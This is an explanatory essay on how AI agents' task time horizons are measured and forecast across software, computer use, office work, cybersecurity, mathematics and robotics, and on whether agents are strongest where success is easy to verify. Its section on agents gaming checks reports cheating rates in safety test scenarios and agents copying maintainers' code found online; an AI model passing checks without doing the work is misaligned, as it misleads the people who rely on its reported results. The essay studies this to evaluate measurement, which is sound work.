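So an agent's horizon can grow tenfold without a tenfold improvement in every part of its work. In this case, accuracy per step rose by less than one percentage point. But the formula doesn't explain why errors should keep falling at a constant rate. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that, under a standard scaling law, halving the error through pretraining alone takes about 90 times as much computing power, so larger training runs alone cannot explain the horizon doubling every few months. The formula also leaves out agents' ability to notice and fix their own mistakes, and it treats every step as equally risky, although agents' failures cluster on particular tasks.

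The same formula can produce all three shapes of trend. Suppose an agent starts with an error rate of 1 percent per step, which then falls over four equal periods. If the error rate halves in each period, it ends at 0.06 percent and the horizon grows to about 1,100 steps, following a straight line on a logarithmic chart. If it falls by 0.25 percentage points in each period, it ends at zero and the horizon becomes infinite. If 0.2 percentage points of the error can never be removed and the rest halves in each period, the error rate ends at 0.25 percent and the horizon reaches 277 steps, approaching a ceiling of 346. The final accuracies per step in the three cases are 99.94, 100 and 99.75 percent.

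## Does the trend hold outside software?

All these curves describe software tasks, but most work isn't software. Marcus concludes that METR's chart supports no claims about other work, while METR replies that horizons in other domains have grown similarly. Both can be partly right, because agents can be far worse at one kind of work than another and still improve at both at the same rate. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

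If horizons in a domain are shorter than in software but grow at the same rate, the domain trails software by a fixed time. For example, if its horizons are 50 times shorter and horizons in both domains double every four months, it reaches any given horizon 5.6 doublings, or about 23 months, after software does. The delay grows over time if the domain's horizons grow more slowly. If software horizons double every four months and the other domain's double every 20 months, the ratio between them doubles every five months.

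### METR's comparison of domains in 2025

In July 2025, METR estimated time horizons from nine existing benchmarks with public scores. Few had proper human baselines, so METR assembled human completion times from whatever data was available.

| Benchmark | Content | Source of the human times |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | Kwa timed himself on sample questions |
| Mock AIME | Harder competition mathematics | Kwa's estimate of how contestants should divide 180 minutes among 15 questions |
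| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | Estimates for an engineer who already knows the code |
| OSWorld | Short jobs on a desktop computer | Length of human demonstrations, adjusted for people's 72 percent success rate |
| WebArena | Jobs on websites | Recordings of people doing the tasks |

For many benchmarks, the only published result for each model is its overall score, which isn't enough to fit both the height and the slope of a success curve. In these cases, METR assumed the average slope from its own software suite and calculated the horizon that would produce the observed score. On that suite, this shortcut gave horizons within a factor of two of the full method's, and usually within 25 percent. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, the true slope was much steeper than the assumed one, and the shortcut made progress look too fast.

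In science questions, mathematics contests and software, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, and these doubled every two to six months. Horizons for computer use, meaning work through a screen or a web page, were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. METR put computer use about two years behind, consistent with a 50-fold gap and a four-month doubling time. The exception was Tesla's self-driving system, for which METR measured driving time between failures and found that it doubled only about every 20 months.

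METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential, but its sample overrepresents domains with fast progress. People tend to build benchmarks where they expect models to improve soon, and benchmark tasks are easy to run and score, which makes them convenient for training. Management and nursing, which METR describes as the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, hardly appear. Self-driving was the only domain where METR used results from outside a benchmark, and its progress was the slowest. That is a reason to doubt that the benchmark rate applies to practical work, though one specialised driving system can't show that all such work improves slowly.

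METR also had too few domains with short horizons to know whether such domains would catch up or stagnate, but computer use has since provided a test.

### Computer use, a year and a half later

When Ho wrote about OSWorld in 2025, the best systems completed a little over 40 percent of its tasks. People completed about 73 percent, taking a median of just under two minutes. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had completed 86 percent of the tasks in a revised version, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, and the best system of any kind had completed 90.2 percent.

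XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduced 108 much longer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim. It must read the company's policy, operate an old web portal, match receipts against emails and bank records, revise the claim when a new email arrives, and ask the user about an inconsistency. Programs do most of the grading by checking the final state of the computer at 27 points on average, and AI judges contribute about 12 percent of the total score.

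Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5 percent on the older benchmark but completed only 20.6 percent of the new tasks, although it earned 54.8 percent when partial progress counted. That looks like a collapse, but longer tasks alone would produce most of it. METR's shortcut can be simplified by treating every task in a benchmark as if it had the median length T. A model with an overall success rate s then has a 50% horizon of

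h = T · 2^(logit(s) / 0.6),

where 0.6 is METR's average slope. The older benchmark gives Claude Opus 4.8 a horizon of 13 minutes and the new one gives 20. The agent that nearly solved the two-minute tasks did about as well on the long ones as its earlier score predicted.

Computer-use horizons were about two minutes in March 2025, a fiftieth of those in software. By June 2026 they had reached 13 to 20 minutes, which is about three doublings, or one every five months. But the gap with software had not closed. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, had a horizon of 12 hours on METR's software tasks, 36 to 55 times as long as the June 2026 horizon for computer use.

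These figures are rough, and the 20 minutes may be too high. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed only 20 to 24 percent of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, and neither completed any that take more than 163 minutes. XLANG Lab also found that agents struggled with some tasks people consider easy, so length is not the only obstacle.

The reasons for failure have also changed. METR noted that inaccurate mouse clicks caused three quarters of the failures in the original OSWorld study. On the new tasks, agents usually clicked and typed competently, but they forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived while they were working, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped final checks. Every model spent less than 7 percent of its effort on recovering from mistakes and repairing them.

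Newer models score much higher. Steel.dev lists Claude Fable 5.1 as completing 41.7 percent of tasks, about double Claude Opus 4.8's rate. That would put Fable 5.1's horizon at roughly an hour. Anthropic changed some of the tasks and the grading for that run, so part of the gain may not reflect better performance. The leaderboard's headline figures also include partial credit, which raises every system's score. An agent from the company Simular scores 73 percent with partial credit but completes only 28 percent of the tasks.

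### Thousands of tasks from the labour market

Even long computer-use tasks cover a small part of what people do for a living. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) drew their tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what workers in each occupation do. They used GPT-4 to pick out the 11,768 tasks, out of 18,786, in which a language model might save at least a tenth of the time. They then used GPT-5 to write short scenarios based on these tasks. Each scenario included all the necessary information and had a solution that a model could deliver as text.

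The researchers collected answers of up to 700 words from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. They recruited American workers with at least six months' experience in the relevant occupation and did not tell them the answers came from AI. Each worker checked that a scenario was realistic, rated answers from five models, and estimated how long the task would take a person. By July 2026 the survey had 60,845 usable ratings covering 6,648 tasks, with a median length of 2.75 hours.

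Workers rated the answers from 1 to 9 by how a manager would judge them. A 1 means starting again from scratch, and scores of 4 to 6 mean the answer is useful after editing. A 7 means the answer is just good enough without edits, an 8 means it is average, and a 9 means it is superior. The main analysis counts 7 or more as a success, and 60 percent of the answers reached that level.

Making a task ten times longer barely lowers the success rate, from 60 percent to about 53 percent. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to METR's data, they found a slope four times as steep, which would lower the rate from 60 percent to 34 percent. They compare METR's pattern to a crashing wave, because when a steep curve shifts to the right, models quickly go from almost always failing at tasks of a certain length to almost always succeeding. They compare their own pattern to a rising tide,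 in which models get somewhat better at everything at once.

Success rates differed less between occupations than one might expect, ranging from 50 percent for legal work to 69 percent for the written tasks in installation, maintenance and repair. In half of the 22 job families, task length had no clear relationship with success.

The way the survey presents and grades tasks probably does more to flatten the curve than the occupation does. Mertens and colleagues suggest that the curve is flatter because ordinary work is more varied than METR's software problems and less often has a single right answer. That explanation is doubtful because, in their own results, the curve for computing and mathematics jobs is about as flat as the overall one. A week of real work involves finding information, trying things and correcting mistakes. In the survey, a scenario of about 150 words supplies the information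 in advance, and a 700-word answer leaves little room for a long chain of errors. The worker then judges whether the answer looks acceptable, not what happens when somebody acts on it.

Bad estimates of task length would also flatten the curve, but the typical estimate would have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to reconcile the two slopes. Mertens and colleagues consider an error that large implausible. Barry's work for METR supports them, since the expert guesses he studied were usually off by less. But survey workers imagining a scenario may estimate less accurately than METR's experts, and nearly all the workers gave their estimates after reading the AI answers.

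### Five minutes or 70 hours

To measure growth, Mertens and colleagues fitted a curve to the best models of each quarter:

logit(p) = α + δR + β · log₁₀ T.

Here p is the chance of success, R is the model's release date and T is the length of the task. The coefficient δ measures how fast models improve, and β, which is negative, measures how much success falls as tasks get longer. In the second quarter of 2024, the best models succeeded at 60 percent of tasks that take about an hour and a half. The task length at any fixed success rate then doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's trend. At that pace, the task length at 60 percent success would have reached about 70 hours by the third quarter of 2025.

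At 80 percent success, however, the horizon for text-based office and professional work never exceeded about five minutes during the period. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes on METR's software tasks and a 50 percent horizon of just over two hours. So office and professional work looks much easier than software at 60 percent success and harder at 80 percent. Both comparisons are valid, because when success rates fall only slowly as tasks get longer, the horizons for different thresholds are very far apart.

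The five-minute figure is also an extrapolation, because 99 percent of the tasks in the survey take longer than about six minutes. Nobody has observed AI models succeeding at 80 percent of five-minute tasks and then failing at longer ones. The figure means that the fitted success rate stayed below 80 percent even on six-minute tasks, although it rose from 67 percent in the second quarter of 2024.

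For this reason Mertens and colleagues prefer to track success rates at a given task length. With p held constant, their equation gives

doubling time = 0.301 · |β| / δ.

The flatter the curve of success against task length, the smaller |β| and the shorter the doubling time, even if the models hardly improve. In these data, success falls by only about two percentage points when task length doubles, so a model that gains two points has doubled its horizon. On METR's steeper curve, doubling the horizon requires a gain of about eight points.

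The same progress looks slower when measured by success rates. The failure rate halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years, depending on task length. This estimate also changed less as ratings were added. A version from March 2026, based on about 17,000 ratings, put the doubling time at 3.8 months and the halving time of failures at 2.4 to 3.2 years. With more than three times as many ratings, the estimated doubling time fell by 29 percent, while the estimated halving times fell by 9 to 14 percent.

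If the trend continued, the best models would do most of these tasks acceptably 88 to 97 percent of the time by 2030. Mertens and colleagues treat this range as an upper bound because they expect the growth in computing power to slow. Their data end with models from August 2025, so they can't show whether progress has accelerated since then.

### Cybersecurity and mathematics have outgrown their tests

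The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures cybersecurity horizons at 80 percent success. Its tasks require an agent to find and exploit a weakness in a target system, and just over a third of them have measured expert times. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026. Leaving out any single model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated eight months.

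Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. Within about eight months, Claude Mythos Preview solved all six tasks that take experts more than eight hours, on every attempt. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes almost five doublings, or 23 months at the earlier pace. AISI can't tell whether this was a single jump or the start of a faster trend, because its longest task takes 12 hours and the newest models fail too rarely for it to estimate their horizons. The measurements would be even less informative if AISI did not limit how much text a model can process per task.

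Lyptus Research found that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of about three hours on offensive cybersecurity tasks at 50 percent success, and that horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024 (The Decoder, *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*). Three hours is a quarter of Claude Opus 4.6's horizon on METR's suite, a gap of two doublings. Three groups agree on the rapid growth, so it is hard to dismiss as an accident of METR's tasks. But cybersecurity is close to software engineering, and METR's own suite includes some of it, so these results do little to answer Marcus.

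In mathematics, METR suggested in 2025 that future work use FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems, because its ceiling was much higher than those of other question sets. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on Tier 4, the hardest part, and credits it with helping to solve long-standing open problems. AI progress in mathematics has clearly kept pace with progress in software, but contest questions can no longer measure the difference between them.

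### Office workflows and robots

The most recent scores for office work come from AutomationBench, which tests agents on business workflows. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 53.9 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 has 51.4, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. The software company Vellum collected earlier scores of 17.4 percent for Claude Fable 5 and 31.4 percent for Claude Fable 5.1, so each of the two updates more than doubled the ratio of successes to failures.

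Converting that improvement into a time horizon requires knowing how success depends on task length. With METR's average slope, the gain from 17.4 to 51.4 percent equals 2.7 doublings. With the flat slope that Mertens and colleagues found, it equals about 20 doublings. The scores show fast progress in office work, but not how it compares with METR's time-horizon trend.

Robotics has seen an even larger jump. On RoboDojo, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent, compared with 27.6 percent for Claude Fable 5.1 and 29.8 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Zvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes Anthropic's description of the benchmark, which requires a model to control a simulated two-armed robot from camera images. Claude Fable 5.2 also outperformed most systems built specifically for robots, and Anthropic filmed it using real robots to solve a puzzle cube and unscrew a bottle cap.

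This counts against the view that language models improve only at language and code. But one jump between two versions of a model does not establish a growth rate, and a simulation leaves out worn parts, unfamiliar rooms and the consequences of dropping things. Tesla's 20-month doubling time is the only long-run figure here for machines that act in the physical world.

### Does a broad index answer the objection?

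Defenders of the trend can also cite the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and has risen steadily too. Most of those benchmarks have answers that a program can check, in subjects such as mathematics, science and coding. The index is broader than METR's suite but, like METR's comparison of domains, it does not measure progress, or the lack of it, in work for which nobody has built a benchmark.

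The way the index combines benchmarks hides differences even among the ones it includes. It uses a simplified form of the item response formula that Liu and colleagues applied to single tasks, but fits it to whole benchmarks. Each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope, which describes how strongly its scores respond to a model's ability. If models are far worse at computer use than at coding, the computer-use benchmark gets a higher difficulty. If they improve at some skill only a tenth as fast as at coding, that skill's benchmark gets a slope one tenth as large. In both cases the formula can fit every score perfectly, and the index rises exactly as it would without the lag.

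The index does support the narrower conclusion that models that get better at METR's software tasks also tend to get better at a wide range of other tests, because it has risen along with METR's 80% horizons. That would be unlikely if AI companies were improving only the skills that METR measures. But only results for a particular kind of work can show how far behind it is, or whether it is catching up.

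### Levels and rates by domain

The thresholds and grading differ so much that the levels in this table do not form a ranking.

| Domain | Latest level | Growth | Success threshold | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 40 hours (November 2026) | Doubles every 3.6 months | 50% | Mainly automatic checks |
| Mathematics | 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 | Contest horizon doubled about every 3 months up to 2025 | None for the latest score | Comparison with known answers |
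| Cybersecurity | Beyond the longest tasks, 8 to 12 hours (spring 2026) | Doubled every 4.7 months up to February 2026 | 80% | Success against a test system |
| Computer use | 13 to 20 minutes (June 2026), perhaps an hour since | Doubles roughly every 5 months | 50% | Final state of the computer, mostly checked by programs |
| Text-based tasks in many occupations | About 70 hours at 60%, under 5 minutes at 80% (third quarter of 2025) | Doubles every 2.7 months; failures halve every 2.2 to 2.8 years | 60% and 80% | Ratings by experienced workers |
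| Office workflows | 53.9% on AutomationBench (November 2026) | 17.4% to 51.4% over two Claude updates | None | Benchmark score |
| Robotics | 64.9% on RoboDojo (November 2026) | 27.6% to 64.9% in one Claude update | None | Benchmark score in simulation |
| Self-driving | – | Doubled about every 20 months up to 2025 | None; time between failures | Failures while driving |

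## Are agents strongest where success is cheap to check?

In most domains where AI improves quickly, a program can immediately check whether an answer is right. A task is verifiable if a person or, often, a program can check its result quickly, objectively and with little effort. Critics who raise the verifiability objection argue that agents are much better at verifiable tasks than at other work, and that the charts cover almost only verifiable tasks, so forecasts based on the charts are too optimistic about work in general.

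### Training and measurement

The objection joins a claim about training to a claim about measurement. The training claim is that AI companies improve models most where a program can grade the answers, through a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and a program gives each attempt a reward r of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Training then makes the steps in the better attempts more likely. In one common version, each attempt's weight is its reward minus the group's average:

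Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄.

If two of eight attempts pass, r̄ is 0.25, so each passing attempt gets a weight of 0.75 and each failing attempt gets −0.25. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

A program can grade an attempt at almost no cost. If an expert needed ten minutes for each, grading a million attempts would take about 83 working years. Newsroom America attributes the gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which it says is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a new research direction.

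One criticism of benchmarks is that they leave out the work at which models are worse. Naam argues that researchers need results they can judge mechanically, which favours tasks with clear-cut answers. METR's original paper acknowledges this. Witkin quotes its list of differences between METR's tasks and real ones, which begins with automatic scoring. Such scoring restricts the form a solution can take, so the tasks are less open-ended and require fewer value judgments. Lee adds that in real workplaces it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the result is any good.

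In his January note for METR, Kwa argued that any program that can grade a benchmark can also be used to reward models in training. To make gradable tasks that don't overestimate real-world performance at all, METR would therefore have to build more realistic training environments than the AI companies do, which he called hard.

A little algebra shows why the objection needs both claims. Among tasks of a given length, let p_v be an agent's success rate on verifiable tasks and p_u its rate on the rest. If unverifiable tasks make up a share b of the benchmark and w of real work, the benchmark overstates the agent's real success rate by

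(w − b) · (p_v − p_u).

A benchmark with too many verifiable tasks overstates agents' success on real work only if agents do worse on other tasks. If half of real work is verifiable, and an agent succeeds on 60 percent of that half and 20 percent of the rest, its true success rate is 40 percent. A benchmark with only verifiable tasks would show 60 percent. Fulcrum's *Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios* makes the same point statistically, arguing that human working time is a sufficient measure of difficulty only if a clean two-hour problem and a fuzzy one have the same success rate.

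As with the gaps between domains, the effect on forecasts depends on how fast each horizon grows. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours on verifiable tasks and 5 hours on the rest, and its success rate falls equally steeply with task length on both. For an even mix of the two, the overall horizon is the geometric mean, about 14 hours. If both horizons double every 3.6 months, the mix reaches any given horizon about five and a half months later than verifiable tasks do. If the horizon on unverifiable tasks doubles only every 7.2 months, the overall horizon doubles every 4.8 months, and an employer who needs a 40-hour horizon on both kinds of task would have to wait almost 22 months.

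### Messy tasks inside METR's suite

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues looked for such a difference. They scored their HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for messiness, using 16 features of real work that benchmarks tend to leave out, such as limited resources, unfamiliar problems, and surroundings that change while the agent works. Among tasks of equal length, models did worse on the messier ones. But performance rose at a similar pace on messier and cleaner tasks, and the researchers found no plateau specific to the messier ones.

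That favours a fixed delay over a growing one, but only for a mild kind of messiness. Every task in the suite, including the messiest, was scored automatically, so the comparison excluded work that no program can grade. Kwa and colleagues read the records of 63 failed attempts and noticed that agents still struggled when they lacked clear feedback or had to seek out information themselves.

A later test on newer models found even less. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, a 2026 LessWrong post, tested several explanations for why agents are so much stronger at some tasks than others. One, proposed by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, is that they do best on software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and need few new ideas. The post used GPT-5.4 to enter the environment of each HCAST and RE-Bench task and answer about 25 questions, most of them yes or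 no, including whether an agent could cheaply check its own score an unlimited number of times. The post then compared four models' success rates on each task with the rates that their time-horizon curves predict for a task of that length. Two of the models came from OpenAI (GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2) and two from Anthropic (versions 4.5 and 4.6 of Claude Opus).

Agents did not clearly do better on tasks where success was easy to check. The three factors that the researcher had named in advance as most promising had small effects, one of them in the opposite direction to the one predicted. The only statistically significant factor in a wider set was whether an agent could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew, and it was significant on only one of three measures.

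The researcher called this mostly a null result and still believes that agents' strengths are uneven. The test had the same limit as the messiness scores. All its tasks were graded automatically, so it could only compare tasks with a handy checker to tasks with a less handy one. The result suggests that ease of checking doesn't explain much of the variation within METR's suite, but the verifiability objection is mainly about tasks outside the suite.

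### Code that passes its tests

Another approach is to grade the same work twice. In August 2025 METR gave 18 tasks from two large open-source software projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours each, and 1.3 hours on average. METR ran the maintainers' own tests, which the agent had not seen, on the results. For a sample of the results, a person then judged whether the project could accept the code without substantial further work.

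The agent passed the tests 38 percent of the time, plus or minus 19 points. METR graded 15 results by hand, and none was ready to merge.

| Problem in the agent's code | Passed the tests (4 results) | Failed the tests (11 results) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests of its own | 100% | 91% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting errors | 75% | 73% |
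| Other weaknesses, such as brittle or verbose code | 50% | 64% |

The tests measured the core function, as intended. Other problems were about as common in code that passed as in code that failed, so the test results were little help in detecting them.

The sample of 15 is small. Zero out of 15 is compatible with a true rate of up to 18 percent, and zero out of the four that passed the tests is compatible with up to 53 percent. The code also had considerable value. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to repair a result that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the maintainers had taken for the whole task. The repair times were rough guesses by METR's reviewers, who had not written the original code.

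METR chose two projects with hundreds of contributors and strict standards, and gave the agent a simple set-up. Better instructions might fix faults such as missing documentation. The experiment shows that automatic scores can badly overstate how finished work is, but it can't show that an agent is unable to finish it. METR saw decent, if incomplete, progress on the softer requirements and thought agents might be improving on these as fast as on the code, though from a lower starting point.

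### Designing evaluations and judging arguments

The clearest weakness of newer models is judgment. In early 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). The Frontier Risk Report found that agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human experts" but were exceptionally strong on problems that are easy to "hill-climb", where an agent can try many approaches and see with little effort which ones help. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) quotes both passages.

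MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI, shows how much an agent can do by hill-climbing. According to a passage quoted in *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line toolkit for biologists, a job that Epoch AI believed would take an engineer weeks. Two working weeks would be almost seven times the model's 12-hour horizon on METR's suite. One success isn't enough to establish a horizon, but METR also thought agents did better on MirrorCode. It suggested that this may be because the tasks come with a precise specification that an agent can check its work against, or because AI companies already train on similar tasks.

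In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues tested judgment directly, using two tasks that matter for automating AI research. One was to design new AI evaluations, which is METR's own specialty. METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. No program could have made that assessment, because an evaluation's value depends on whether researchers learn something they want to know from it. In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

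METR (2026) had already used a dataset of rated arguments, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), in its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September. LMCA shows how one can measure judgment. It contains 560 texts that take a position on a question in philosophy, decision theory or AI safety, and 1,461 arguments against them. Experts rated each argument on seven dimensions, such as how central, strong and correct it is. A model rates the same arguments, and Epoch AI explains that its score is 100 times the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts'.

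Because experts disagree, even an excellent judge would not score 100. Cooper and colleagues estimate a practical ceiling of about 85, based on about 50 arguments that four to six people rated independently and then discussed for seven to eight hours in total. Emery Cooper rated nearly all the arguments in the full set, so some of a model's shortfall may reflect disagreement with one person's taste. This can't explain all of it, because the experts agree with one another much more than models agree with them.

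Cooper and colleagues combine LMCA with two other tests of reasoning about questions that evidence can't readily settle. One asks whether a model's answers are logically consistent, for example whether it ever rates "A and B" as likelier than A alone. The other is a set of multiple-choice questions in decision theory. LMCA counts for 60 percent of the index and the other two for 20 percent each, which gives a ceiling of

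0.6 · 85 + 0.2 · 100 + 0.2 · 100 = 91.

In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6. Results on the individual parts only partly fit the verifiability objection. Models have nearly solved the multiple-choice questions, which have definite answers, and Claude Fable 5 gets 98 percent right. Models are well below the ceiling on LMCA, which depends on expert opinion. But they are also well below it on consistency, even though a program can check whether two probabilities contradict each other.

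### The mathematical proofs of 2026

Mathematics is the strongest example of rapid progress where success is easy to check. Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. An agent can submit a step, see it rejected, and try again thousands of times without a mathematician having to check each attempt. In November 2026 Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, with a Lean proof of 17.4 million lines. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines. Shortening a proof is an almost ideal task for an agent, because Lean confirms that the shorter version still works and the number of lines measures the improvement.

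The same post calls AI "remarkably bad" at writing. That is one blogger's opinion, but writing does differ from mathematics in that nobody has a program that reliably tells good prose from bad.

The proofs are also evidence against a narrow version of the objection, that easy checking produces only trial and error with known methods. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computation, relies on a construction that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz called completely new, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026). Lean can verify a proof but can't identify in advance which ideas are worth pursuing. Models have evidently acquired some ability to judge this, and checks on finished proofs may have been enough to teach it.

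Work that passes a check can still have faults the check doesn't cover. A committee of five outside experts accepted OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined. But in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues said the earlier human work behind it had not received proper credit, which no proof checker tests for.

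### When agents game the check

Most checkers are easier to fool than Lean, and an agent trained to satisfy one may learn to pass without doing the work. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published cheating rates from 25 test scenarios in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. The scenarios are safety tests, so the rates in ordinary work may differ, but the low figures show that modern training does not inevitably produce heavy cheating.

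Loopholes matter most on the hardest tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds honestly with probability p, and the checker accepts a share f of its failures. The share of accepted results that are false is then

(1 − p)f / (p + (1 − p)f).

If 5 percent of failed attempts are accepted as successes (f = 5 percent), an agent that succeeds at 90 percent of its tasks has about one false result in every 180 accepted. On tasks where it succeeds only 5 percent of the time, almost half of the accepted results are false. In training, nearly half of the rewards on those tasks would go to faking. On a chart of time horizons, the error would be largest among the longest tasks, which determine the newest models' horizons.

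METR gives an attempt no credit if it catches the agent cheating, so cheating raises a horizon only when it goes undetected. Scoring detected cheating as zero lowers the horizon, perhaps too much, since the agent might have been able to solve the task honestly. In the August 2025 comparison, some agents found the maintainers' finished code online, and METR excluded those attempts.

### Does judgment improve too?

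The main reply to the objection is that models are also improving on work that is hard to check. On METR's evaluation-design task, models were "clearly below the bar" a year ago, while newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar". METR's staff still found none of the designs useful, so the bar is apparently lower than what they would use. The models have improved, but two verbal grades aren't enough to calculate a doubling time or to tell whether judgment is improving faster or slower than coding. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

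The reasoning index provides a longer series of scores, which have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024 with no sign of flattening. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that LMCA will begin to saturate around August 2027. Mertens and colleagues had experienced workers in many occupations rate the answers, without a program to grade them, and these ratings also rose steadily. Both series contradict the strong form of the objection, that progress stops where answers can't be checked automatically. Neither uses units comparable to METR's hours.

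The rise may be partly due to transfer, since habits that a model learns from checkable problems, such as testing an idea before relying on it or noticing a contradiction, should help with other work too. The evidence so far suggests partial transfer. Claude Fable 5 was Anthropic's best model on many outside benchmarks in August, yet Claude Opus 5 beat it on the reasoning index. If transfer were complete, Fable 5 would more likely have led there too. The comparison isn't clean, though, because Fable 5 refused some of the questions and Cooper and colleagues filled those gaps with answers from Opus 5.

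Companies could also extend the training method by letting models do the grading. METR raised this possibility in 2025, reasoning that the gap between automatic and holistic scores is less likely to be a fundamental barrier if AI judges can give useful rewards for qualitative work. Cooper and colleagues have models grade arguments on a small scale. One model writes a new argument against a position, and a second rates it using the rubric, the existing arguments and their expert ratings. The second model's ratings are fairly accurate.

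So a kind of work can become easier to verify. Experts made 2,140 ratings for LMCA, and anyone with access can now use them to grade a model's judgment automatically, as often as they like. A company could pay for similar ratings in law or management and train on them. The obstacle is that, under the loophole formula, an AI judge that accepts even a small share of persuasive but wrong answers would reward many of them on difficult questions. Newsroom America quotes no expert who thinks the matter is close to settled. Sayash Kapoor, one of the Princeton researchers on reliability, welcomed METR's more creative tests, was not surprised by the results, and said a fuller understanding needs much more work.

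### Other explanations for the gap

Tasks that are hard to check also differ from software puzzles in other ways that could make agents worse at them. The most obvious is missing context. Kwa and colleagues had people and agents repair METR's own internal software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. Agents did worse than the maintainers' times would predict, but about as well as the contractors' times would predict. A lack of background knowledge was therefore enough to explain the shortfall, without any effect from verifiability.

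OpenAI's figures on its own researchers' tasks also suggest that ease of checking doesn't fully explain where agents succeed. *Research acceleration* reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 percent of those that involved launching them, and 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. In a broader breakdown that TechRadar reports, the success rates were 69 percent for communication, 58 percent for analysis and 43 percent for research infrastructure. If ease of checking decided everything, agents should do well at serving code, since engineers can test whether it runs and measure its speed, and badly at communication. Agents may struggle with serving code because the work depends on knowing a large private system. But the categories may also differ in task length, and a message may have to meet a lower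 standard than code that millions of people depend on.

Scarce training data could also explain why agents are weaker in some domains. Models are trained on vast amounts of public code and mathematics, but on few records of how a manager settled a dispute or why a laboratory dropped a project. Scarcity can't explain everything, though, because prose is the most plentiful training material. If AI writing is as bad as Zvi says, the lack of a reliable grader is a better explanation.

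An easy check can help during the work itself as well as in training. An agent that can run a test after every change will catch mistakes that an agent writing a research plan can't. People also benefit from quick feedback, so it favors agents only to the extent that they use it better, for example by making hundreds of attempts in an afternoon.

Each explanation implies a different remedy, and an experiment could try them one at a time on the same set of tasks.

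| Explanation | Change that should narrow the gap |
|---|---|
| No rewards for this work in training | Train on the same material, with and without expert grades as rewards |
| Missing context | Give the agent the project's history and notes, and let it ask colleagues |
| Scarce training data | Add ungraded examples of the work |
| No feedback while working | Give the agent a checker to run, with no further training |

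Outsiders could run the context and feedback experiments today. The training experiments need a company willing to train otherwise identical models, and none appears to have published such a comparison.

A forecaster could find out whether the gap is closing without knowing its cause. METR or anyone else could test this by giving every new model the same expert-graded tasks for a couple of years, mixing in human work so that the graders could not tell which work was human. The graders would have to keep their standards constant as the models improved. This would also cost far more than using a program that checks answers in seconds, which is why the charts cover mostly verifiable tasks.

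## Do agents perform as well on real work as the charts suggest?

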